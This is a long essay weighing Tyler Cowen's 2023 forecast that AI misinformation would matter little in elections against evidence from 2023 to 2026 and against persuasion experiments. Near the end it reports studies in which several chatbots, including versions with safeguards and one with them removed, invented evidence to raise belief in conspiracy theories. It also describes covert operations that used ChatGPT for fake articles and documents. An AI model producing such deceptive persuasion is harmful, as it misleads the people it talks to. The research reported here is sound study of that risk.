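# Tyler Cowen on AI misinformation and elections

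## Cowen's argument that demand limits misinformation

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution with fellow economist Alex Tabarrok, and in 2023 he also had a regular opinion column at Bloomberg. Early that autumn, he used the column to predict that AI-generated misinformation would not be a major problem in the 2024 US presidential campaign. He argued that people believe political falsehoods mostly because they want to, and that they already have far more falsehoods available than they can use, so a technology that produces more should change little.

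Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person passing them on knows they are false. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. In 2023, people worried that generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, had made both very cheap to produce. Anyone could now make a deepfake, a realistic recording or picture of something that never happened, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write fluent propaganda nonstop.

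The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press in December 2023, in a story carried by Fortune, that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. He imagined fake footage of President Biden being taken to hospital, of bank runs and of bombings. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies misinformation at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in the same story that people have evolved to believe what looks and sounds real. Meanwhile, the journalist Mathew Ingram relayed a *Washington Post* report that universities and government agencies were cutting back or closing research programmes on misinformation, under legal pressure from conservatives who accused them of helping technology companies to censor.

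These fears rest on a supply-side explanation, in which misinformation spreads because it is easy to produce, plentiful or convincing, so better tools make it worse. The political scientist Joshua Tucker, in a remark quoted by the Election Law Blog, said that social media had lowered the barriers to spreading misinformation, that AI had now lowered the barriers to producing it, and that the combination should worry everyone. Cowen holds a demand-side explanation, in which people's wants and attention limit how far misinformation spreads.

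### The column

Bloomberg had published Cowen's column by 5 October 2023. A month later The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the column's opening as *People want to believe* (2023). In the second paragraph, Cowen predicts that AI will not matter much "only because so many other forms of misinformation are already so rife."

Cowen argues that misinformation is a problem of demand rather than supply. When a market has a glut, buyers determine how much is sold. A second bakery will not make people eat more bread in a town that already throws half of it away every evening, and Cowen thinks lies have been oversupplied in this way for a long time.

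His main example is the belief that Donald Trump really won the 2020 election. Some aggrieved Trump supporters wanted such a story, and Trump supplied it. Nobody needed an AI-generated video of officials fabricating ballots, and in 2020 nobody could have made a good one. Photo manipulation did not drive the story either. Believers asked for no proof, or even pseudo-proof, and contrary evidence did not shake them. (The Associated Press story with Etzioni's warning rather bears this out. It opens with the old tales of suitcases full of ballots and dead people voting, still in circulation three years on, and reports that 57% of Republicans did not think Biden had legitimately won.)

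Cowen's other example is the false story that Barack Obama was born abroad. He argues that it spread because many people already wanted to believe Obama was not a real American and picked up a few tidbits, not because someone forged an Indonesian birth certificate. The release of the actual US certificate did not change their minds. Cowen concludes that misinformation is in many cases "a fundamentally low-tech product." Researchers use the term "cheap fakes" for visual deceptions made without AI, by editing, mislabelling or staging, but the election and birth stories hardly needed even those.

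The 2020 example supports Cowen's argument less clearly than he suggests, though. Trump supplied the false story as a sitting president with an enormous audience, and it is hard to imagine as many people believing it if he had conceded. The source of a falsehood seems to matter a good deal, even if the quantity and polish of misinformation do not.

According to Cowen, "attention and focality on the demand side" are scarce. Something is focal when many people converge on it without arranging to do so beforehand. Potentially gullible people already meet more lies in a day than they can evaluate, so what matters is how badly they want to have been wronged, what grudges they hold and against whom, and how easily they can find like-minded people and form what Cowen calls a misinformation affinity group.

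Cowen writes that AI should not worsen any of that, at least not through "obvious, first-order effects". He leaves room for indirect effects because any major social change has ramifications through many channels. He also briefly suggests that large language models might help by letting people ask for relatively objective answers. He ends the column by granting that AI "will add to the problem", but doubts that it will make the problem significantly worse. He therefore expects AI's effect to be small compared with the existing problem, but gives no figure or sign by which to tell a small addition from a significant one.

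One of Cowen's examples fits poorly with his argument that demand limits misinformation. The big social media platforms at first kept the hypothesis that Covid leaked from a laboratory off their sites, but serious people now debate it. Cowen says it survived partly because supply was so plentiful, with both honest truth-seekers and a crowd of scurrilous troublemakers promoting it. He compares the troublemakers to short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and so have a reason to dig up bad news, whatever their motives. This is a fair defence of tolerating dubious claims, but if plentiful supply can keep a possibly true idea alive against resistance, it can presumably do the same for a false one, in which case the spread of misinformation depends partly on supply.

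Cowen dismisses fact-checking as financially unsustainable and too slow. He has little hope for education, because the people who articulate and spread conspiracy theories are often the more educated, while propaganda tends to confuse the uneducated more than it persuades them. He puts more hope in trust, though he admits it might take a while to build. He argues that transparent government that solves some of the day's pressing problems would make people less inclined to believe the worst, as happened for a couple of decades after the United States won the Second World War.

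### What the argument assumes

Suppose a person encounters 100 political falsehoods a day but has attention for only 5. If AI doubles the number to 200, the person still attends to 5. If they believe one in five of those, they form one new false belief a day both before and after AI, despite the larger supply. To do harm, AI would have to make the new falsehoods more convincing, so that the person believes more than one in five, or target them better, so that the five that get attention are the ones the person is most inclined to believe.

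This argument works only if attention *to falsehoods* stays fixed, and finite attention alone does not guarantee that. Suppose the same person meets 100 false items and 900 true ones a day, and reads 50 of them at random. About 5 of the 50 will be false. If the number of falsehoods doubles, about 9 will be false, even though the person still reads only 50 items. (If AI doubles the true items too, the figure goes back to 5.) Cowen's claim about demand fills this gap in the argument. People look for what suits them instead of reading at random, and someone who wants five grievances a day stops at five. The forecast therefore depends much more on how people choose what to read than on how little time they have.

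Suppose only the five most gripping falsehoods get attention, and scores for how gripping falsehoods are run evenly from 0 to 1. The top five average about 0.97 when there are 100 falsehoods and about 0.985 when there are 200, so doubling the supply makes little difference. But if a very few falsehoods are far more gripping than the rest, more attempts mean a better chance of producing one. *The Demand and Supply of Misinformation* (2022) makes a similar argument on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, though Tabarrok apparently wrote the post. In it, demand and supply "both matter" because social media has sped up the evolution of memes from the pace of rabbits to the pace of viruses, and there is money in improving them. The post predates ChatGPT, but a machine that produces variants would seem to have a similar effect.

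### Cowen's other writings

The autumn 2023 column appears to be the only place where Cowen sets out his whole argument about AI and elections, but the ideas behind it are much older. In *Self-Deception as the Root of Political Failure* (Cowen 2003), published in *Public Choice* in 2005, he tries to explain why politics goes wrong even when good information is freely available. People begin with partly inherited loyalties to a religion, a region, a family or a party, and they want to feel good about those loyalties. So they keep and magnify the information that flatters them and discard or reinterpret the rest. In economic terms, information can have negative value to the person who receives it, because it hurts their pride.

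This differs from the standard account, which goes back to the economist Anthony Downs. In that account, voters are ignorant because a single vote almost never decides anything, so learning is not worth the trouble. Free information would help Downs's voters, but not Cowen's, because they discard it. Cowen considers media watchdogs that would expose empty political symbols, but observes that they already exist, "apparently to little avail", since each side concludes that the other is the guilty one. Knowing about self-deception does not help either. Cowen notes that Jean-Paul Sartre built a philosophy around the idea, yet was among the most self-deceived of Western intellectuals about Stalin.

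The paper offers a mechanism for the "demand" in the 2023 column, but it also casts doubt on the column's hopeful aside about chatbots. A chatbot's relatively objective answer is free information, yet if the 2003 theory is right, the people who most need it will not ask for it, or will dismiss it if they find it painful. The aside might still hold for questions that don't threaten anyone's pride, such as where to vote, and for people with no strong loyalties.

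Two Bloomberg columns from 2022 are closer in time to the 2023 forecast. One of them, *Misinformation About Misinformation*, doubts the common belief that misinformation about public health, especially Covid, is worse than ever. Cowen remembers people debating whether a pack or two of cigarettes a day was that bad, and driving without a seat belt because nobody minded. Doctors told his diabetic father to eat lots of pasta and bread. He also notes that laetrile for cancer came before hydroxychloroquine for Covid. But he recalls a more positive attitude to vaccines in his school years, and he ends up "genuinely unsure" whether things have got worse. His evidence is mostly memory, and none of it concerns AI, but the column shows the same instinct as the 2023 forecast, which is to check how much nonsense people believed without a new technology before blaming it.

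Cowen's December 2022 column weighs against the argument that demand limits misinformation. In an excerpt posted on Marginal Revolution as *How will ChatGPT affect American government?*, he warned that interest groups could use ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, to flood the American regulatory process. The public may comment on many new federal rules before they take effect, and Cowen thought software might break that system within a year. He expected the same to happen to letters to members of Congress. The programmers' forum Stack Overflow had already banned ChatGPT's output because there was too much to manage.

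This is consistent with Cowen's argument about elections, which depends on voters having no obligation to take in everything that reaches them. A voter who has already seen a hundred falsehoods in a day loses nothing by ignoring the next one. Volume matters where an institution has committed itself to taking in whatever arrives. An agency that has invited comments cannot so easily stop reading after the first few, and a congressional office treats the amount of mail it receives as evidence of what constituents want.

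### Others who make the same case

Ilya Somin, a law professor and a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason, quoted the column with approval in *The Demand for Political Misinformation is a Bigger Problem than the Supply*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. He had made the same argument earlier about social media in *The Demand for Political Misinformation is a Bigger Danger than the Supply*, also in The Volokh Conspiracy. Somin adds that demand is so strong because voters have little incentive to seek the truth or weigh evidence fairly, so many on both the left and the right behave like "political fans" who eagerly accept whatever favours their side. He also argues that modern government is so large and complicated that even conscientious voters understand most policies only superficially. His preferred remedy is to let people decide more things by "voting with their feet", such as by choosing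 where to live or what to use, because someone whose choice decides the outcome has a reason to get it right.

Cowen contradicts that last step in his 2003 paper, at least for politics. He argues that a voter with real power over the result has more pride at stake and may rely more on old beliefs. His example is Florida in 2000, where officials who could affect a presidential election behaved in "a highly partisan and poorly reasoned fashion." The two men agree that demand is the problem but disagree about what would reduce it.

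*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) provides evidence missing from Cowen's argument. It draws on studies in communication, psychology and political science, and reaches much the same conclusion. It addresses fears that AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation.

On quantity, they argue that more misinformation would spread further only if it were scarce now or some demand for it were unmet, and they find no sign of either. Misinformation is abundant, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, very active minority consumes most of it. These users differ from others in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to misinformation. Conspiracy theories are likewise available everywhere online but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

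Simon and his co-authors respond to the concern that AI will improve the quality of misinformation by noting that Photoshop has let people fake images for decades and that AI can also help honest journalists. People see so much more reliable content than misleading content that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content to favor misinformation overall. To the concern that AI will personalize misinformation, they reply that the expensive part is reaching people, which generative AI does not make cheaper, and that tailored political messages have had small effects.

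Simon, Altay and Mercier also differ from Cowen on how much misinformation people see. Cowen describes a gullible person who encounters lies all day, while they argue that most people see hardly any because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. They may both be right about different people, with Cowen describing the heavy consumers. More supply is harmless if most people are already saturated, but if most have simply not met much misinformation, their safety depends on their continuing to use reliable outlets and on those outlets staying reliable. The three researchers more or less say this when they credit journalists, fact-checkers and professional norms with keeping misinformation rare, whereas Cowen dismissed fact-checking. They also warn that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they don't address the mistakes chatbots make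 when people ask them honest questions.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan likewise recommended paying more attention to the demand for misinformation than to its supply.

### Objections

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert writing about the same elections at about the same time, worried about who would spread disinformation. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, he observes that each US national election since 2016 had brought in one more foreign country, first Russia, then China, then Iran. As the cost of producing disinformation falls, more actors can afford to join. At a conference he attended, US cybersecurity agencies said they also expected "domestic actors" in 2024, which Schneier attributes directly to cheaper production.

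Cowen can accept all of this, because more propagandists would mean more than 100 falsehoods a day competing for the same five places. Schneier himself says distribution is the hard part, since a propagandist needs some fake accounts to post falsehoods and others to amplify the posts. Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a single Chinese campaign.

The reply is weaker against another of Schneier's scenarios. He imagines AI-run accounts, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calls persona bots, that post about an invented daily life, join interest groups, and only occasionally say something political. One such account has negligible influence, but thousands or millions might have much more. They would be an attack on focality, which Cowen counts as scarce. If people settle on a story partly because others seem to have settled on it, then many convincing fake accounts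 could supply both the story and the apparent agreement. Cowen might answer that real affinity groups form around real grudges, which bots cannot create. He does not discuss the case, and whether bots can make a story focal is a factual question that economic reasoning alone cannot settle.

The economist Joshua Gans begins with a point that supports Cowen. He argues that people are more sceptical of what surprises them, so once they know that deepfakes exist, they will dismiss a video that clashes with their expectations. A fake that fits their expectations may fool them, but it won't change their votes, because they had already made up their minds. Gans concludes that a clever manipulator would avoid surprises. If voters think Biden is old, the manipulator would make footage of him looking slightly less old, so that his age matters a little less to their decision. Gans predicted that such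 material would appear and that nobody would notice it.

Cowen could reply that subtle fakes must still compete for attention, and that people don't tend to share mildly flattering clips. He could also reply that campaigns have long used lighting, make-up and editing to the same end, so AI just makes an old trick cheaper. Both replies are reasonable, but neither relies on his argument about demand. The column's examples all involve people who badly wanted to believe something, while Gans is talking about undecided voters who don't want to believe anything in particular and absorb an impression without choosing to. Demand explains little about how those voters are influenced. Gans's prediction is also hard to test, because a count of known fakes would miss the subtle ones he has in mind.

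Gans thinks the general mess will protect people, somewhat as an immune response does, because those who expect fakes believe less of what they see. But the same scepticism also lets people dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Cowen's co-blogger Tabarrok, in *AI and Truth Evasion* (2024), relays the view of Eliot Higgins, head of the investigative group Bellingcat, that AI does its real damage in this way, by giving people permission not to believe true things.

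A demand-side theorist can answer part of this well by pointing out that people who want to reject evidence have never needed AI to do it. Simon and his co-authors mention Trump's questioning of the "Access Hollywood" tape, and argue that partisanship and prior trust in the speaker decide whether such a denial works. Cowen's 2003 paper gives an earlier example, Osama bin Laden's taped confession to the September 11 attacks, which many people in Muslim countries dismissed as a fake. But this answer only covers people who had already taken a side. For anyone else, saying that a tape could be a deepfake was silly in 2001 but had become sensible by 2023.

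## What happened in elections from 2023 to 2026

Cowen predicted that AI misinformation would not be a major problem in 2024, but he never said how to judge whether he was right. He might have meant that there would be few AI fakes, that few people would believe them, that they would not change the result, or that they would not damage people's trust in elections and the news. The prediction could be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. A campaign can be full of fakes that fool nobody, and one fake can fool a few thousand people in a race decided by a few hundred votes. Even a fake that everyone recognizes can make people warier of real footage.

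Fakes are the easiest of these to count, but their number is a poor test of Cowen's forecast because he assumed AI would produce plenty of them. He compared AI with the misinformation people already had, so the fairest test is whether AI misled many more people than would have been misled without it. The evidence on that is mostly indirect.

### Counting the fakes

For their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in the AI Elections Project, WIRED's list of known uses of AI to make political content for 2024 elections worldwide. They judged each case by its apparent intent. A fake recording of a candidate counted as deceptive, while parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question and a candidate's open use of AI did not. By this standard, 39 cases were not deceptive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI avatars to present the news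 and avoid government retribution. A California candidate with laryngitis typed messages that a clone of his voice read to voters.

For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were far more common. In the misinformation that the News Literacy Project documented about the 2024 US election, cheap fakes outnumbered AI content by seven to one, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. One Indian cheap fake cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

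This is good evidence that the deceivers of 2024 did not need AI, but the cost estimates are weaker evidence than they seem. A few hundred dollars is a small expense for a political party but a large one for someone who wants to make a hundred fakes for fun, and a voice actor has to be willing to help and keep quiet about it. Kapoor and Narayanan had also already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were to some extent assessing their own prediction.

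The list is a bigger weakness. Seventy-eight cases is very few for a year of elections around the world, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that either fakes may have been rare or the list may be missing many. They point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries, but both lists contain only what somebody noticed and thought worth recording. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated, which must come to far more than 78.

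Researchers can partly avoid this problem by running a detector over ordinary posts. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, did this for 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the days around Canada's federal election of April 2025. Their detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. On a sample checked by hand, it caught 78% of the AI images and wrongly flagged just under 1% of the real ones, which suggests that about 6.6% of all the images were AI-generated. Around half of the flagged images were harmless or not political. On X, AI images made up 7.9% of images but drew only 0.5% of views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%.

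Those numbers fit Cowen's argument, since a plentiful supply got little attention. However, Livernoche and colleagues found that fabricated images that could pass for news photographs were rare but got more views than most other political ones. They think the danger comes from a few believable fabrications rather than a large volume of them. If so, a larger supply matters somewhat even when attention is scarce.

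### Why the effects seem to have been small

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 and concluded that AI had mattered much less than older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie. Simon and Altay had both helped write *Misinformation reloaded?* in 2023, so they too had expected this result.

Their main reason is that persuading large numbers of voters is hard with any tool. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also repeat their 2023 points about reaching and targeting people, and add that party loyalty, identity and economic circumstances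 do much more to decide votes. The few news sources most people rely on would lose their reputation if a competitor caught them using AI to mislead.

The experiments are strong evidence about advertising, but a deepfake is not quite an advertisement, because viewers can discount an ad when they know a campaign wants their vote, whereas a fake recording passes for evidence. Simon and Altay also grant that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate. Presidential elections have many competing messages, so one would expect to find harm in small contests first. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake ad for losing. Losing candidates are not the best judges of why they lost, but national elections are little help in judging whether this candidate was right.

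### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The most famous example used against the sceptics comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it was made with AI. But Slovakia bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party Smer, which wanted to end military aid to Ukraine, won with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%.

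Nobody knows how many voters believed the recording or changed their vote because of it. To account for the whole gap between the parties, it would have to have switched about one voter in forty from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or kept about twice as many Progressive Slovakia supporters at home. Either effect would be enormous by the standards of the advertising experiments, but a smaller one is quite possible. The recording cannot explain why exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, because the people in those polls had voted after it spread. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) acknowledges several fraudulent deepfakes that people considered impactful, although deception with AI in the 2024 election cycle was otherwise more limited than researchers had expected.

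The other well-known case is the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. In January 2024, shortly before the state's presidential primary, up to 20,000 voters received an automated call in a clone of President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting, according to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined the perpetrator $6 million. Biden won the primary anyway, as a write-in candidate. No one has shown how many people, if any, stayed home because of the call. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that the trick only works on someone who believes the president is phoning them personally to ask them not to vote.

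Even if the call had little effect, Cowen's demand-side explanation does not explain why. His examples are about people who want to believe they were wronged, and hardly anyone wants to believe a false instruction about when to vote. A phone call also doesn't have to compete with many other falsehoods, as a post in a feed does. The call's implausibility and small scale seem more likely to have limited the harm. Existing rules against such calls also let the authorities punish it.

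None of this shows that AI changed the result of a national election. Calvet-Bademunt reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in places including the UK and France.

### Damage to trust

AI fakes may do harm even when they don't change an election's result. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who studies faked images, speaks of a "million cuts", meaning that the harm is gradual and no single fake accounts for it. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner worry that voters who cannot tell what is real will come to believe nothing. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that realistic fakes could deprive the news media of their "epistemic backstop", the authority of a recording to settle what happened. Teaching people about deepfakes may help,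 but it may also lead them to question legitimate material.

The liar's dividend appeared in the 2024 US campaign when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a picture of a large crowd at an airport. The Atlantic Council (2024), a think tank in Washington, described a viral argument that the photograph must be fake because the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd. The plane was angled away from the crowd. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs.

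Sceptics reply that distrust is much older than AI. The people who said the crowd was fake presumably already wanted it to be small. Kapoor and Narayanan blame political polarization for mistrust of the media and two decades of falling revenue for the decline of journalism. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI, including warnings about deepfakes, could itself reduce trust in democracy.

There is some evidence on both sides of whether deepfakes erode trust in general. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media generally than to change how people feel about any one candidate. To show that people are not gullible, Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to be too sceptical of true news. That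 finding is less reassuring about trust, because deepfakes could give people who already doubt too much another reason to doubt. However, surveys show that people still often turn to mainstream media even though they don't trust it much, which they would not do if they believed nothing.

None of these findings separates AI's effect on trust from everything else that lowers it. If AI reduced trust by a fifth of a percentage point a year, trust would fall four points over 20 years, but an ordinary survey would not detect the change from one year to the next. The objection about trust is therefore plausible but hard to test, and an uneventful election does little to refute it.

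### The 2026 midterms

Cowen's forecast was only about 2024, but his explanation should hold for later elections too, and American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) appeared in early October. By the middle of the month, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 such ads, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) relayed a total more than 3,000 times that for the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on AI ads in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

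Viewers often had no way of knowing that a campaign ad was AI-generated, though such an ad need not be misleading, since a campaign may just want a cheap picture. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the websites, X posts and emails of candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025, starting from 12,977 candidates. They found that detectable AI content rose significantly over the period and that campaigns using it often did not disclose it. Challengers used it more than incumbents. State laws on AI in elections seemed to make little difference, perhaps because most of them cover only "materially deceptive" content.

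The ads do not seem to have worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas. Republicans' allies ran nine-tenths of the AI ads, but the party's losses don't show what effect the ads had, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. The ads may have made those losses slightly smaller or slightly larger.

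Foreign propagandists have changed their methods since 2024. In May of that year, Michigan Public (2024) reported, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that AI helped them produce more content and translate it better, but did not help with their main challenge, distribution. That August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had banned accounts producing material about the US presidential campaign and other subjects. It said it had seen no sign that the material reached a meaningful audience.

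A later Iranian operation got further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes seven invented journalists whose operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles in roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small or midsize, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone viewed, liked or answered. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the first article appeared in July 2025, and the pace picked up after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles read as authentic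 enough for legitimate outlets to publish them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

The comments failed much as Cowen or Nimmo would have expected. The articles did better because the operators had to convince only a few editors, who then supplied the audience. An editor who reads pitches from strangers is in a similar position to the agencies in Cowen's 2022 column on public comments. Fluent prose helps persuade such an editor, and AI makes it easy to produce. Simon and Altay's assurance that people rely on trusted sources is also weaker if propagandists can get published in them. Still, the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, not the midterms, and a Facebook following doesn't show how many people read an article.

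The Russian operation in the same report was aimed mainly at Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and partly at politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Antoniuk, the operators ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But the staff seem to have produced most of the centre's material themselves. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

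Some observers had expected worse. A month before the midterms, The Fulcrum published *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), and Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, had warned against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 for stability. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, reported on a meeting researchers had held a few days before the election, and wrote that fundamental questions about AI's reliability and effectiveness remained open. Survey data presented at the meeting showed that election officials worried most about AI's accuracy and about public trust, which many of them regard as their most valuable asset. The data do not show whether voters' trust has fallen.

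### Undetected fakes and the missing comparison

A list like WIRED's includes only fakes that someone has recognized, and even the Canadian researchers' detector missed about a fifth of the AI images in their test. OpenAI can find propagandists who use its own products, but not those who run a downloaded model on their own computers. The known cases may therefore be the clumsier ones, and their failure is weak evidence about how well the others did.

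No one can observe the same election without AI, either. If a fake recording moved 0.2% of voters from one candidate to the other, a pollster would need to question about half a million people before it came out and another half a million afterwards to distinguish the shift from chance. Even then, some other news that week might have caused the change. Sanderson writes in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that "we're still working in the dark." Election records can rule out a very large effect fairly well, but a small one can still decide a close race. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

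## Experiments on whether AI changes beliefs

Researchers can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot and about what, then compare the groups, but they cannot rerun an election without AI. These experiments therefore test Cowen's explanation rather than his forecast. If people believe falsehoods mainly because they want to, arguments for or against a falsehood should change their beliefs little. In four large studies since 2024, arguments changed beliefs a fair amount in both directions.

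### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Some influential theories in psychology amount to a demand-side explanation of conspiracy beliefs, holding that they meet psychological needs and so counterevidence doesn't change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that past attempts had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. They had believers discuss a conspiracy theory of their own choosing with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which responded to each person's reasons for believing it over three rounds. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated.

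Among 2,044 believers, the conversations cut belief in the chosen theory by about 20%. Someone who began at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically have ended near 64, which still leans toward believing, so one conversation usually weakened a belief without ending it. The effect lasted at least two months, appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and extended to conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

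*Science*, which published the study, later attached a warning to it. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. The finding still looks sound. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 show a fall of about 20%, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

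*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) comes closer to Cowen's main example, the belief that Trump won in 2020. Older research held that facts failed to change political views because of motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. Newer work suggests that people usually move toward the evidence. Cowen wrote that contrary evidence did not sway people who believed the election was stolen, but that may be due more to the evidence they happened to see than to what they wanted to believe.

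### Talking people into one

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued for it or against it. The AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence, except in the third experiment, where it had to use only accurate claims. The experiments had no control group without a persuasive conversation, because belief had barely changed in such groups in earlier studies. The results therefore compare the two groups with each other, and each person's belief before and after the conversation.

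The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

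| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The accuracy rule made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory but left it about as effective at debunking one. This was partly because the model sometimes began listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before, though it still persuaded people somewhat by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model in the fourth experiment, behaved as though it already had such a rule. It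 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince.

After the pro-conspiracy conversations in the first experiment, participants had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its original level. This suggests that corrections can work when they come immediately and people sit through them. But because the researchers corrected everyone before they left, nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted.

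The choice of participants matters more for Cowen's argument. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so the study shows that AI can push undecided people toward a falsehood but doesn't show that it can convert firm sceptics. The demand-side explanation never fit these participants or Gans's undecided voters well.

People's willingness to share the theory changed differently from their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by at most 9 points after a conversation promoting the theory, depending on the model, and none of the rises was clearly distinguishable from chance. People seem more careful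 about what they say in public than about what they privately half believe. That should slow the spread of a falsehood from person to person, but it doesn't protect people who hear it directly from the chatbot.

### Candidates and policies

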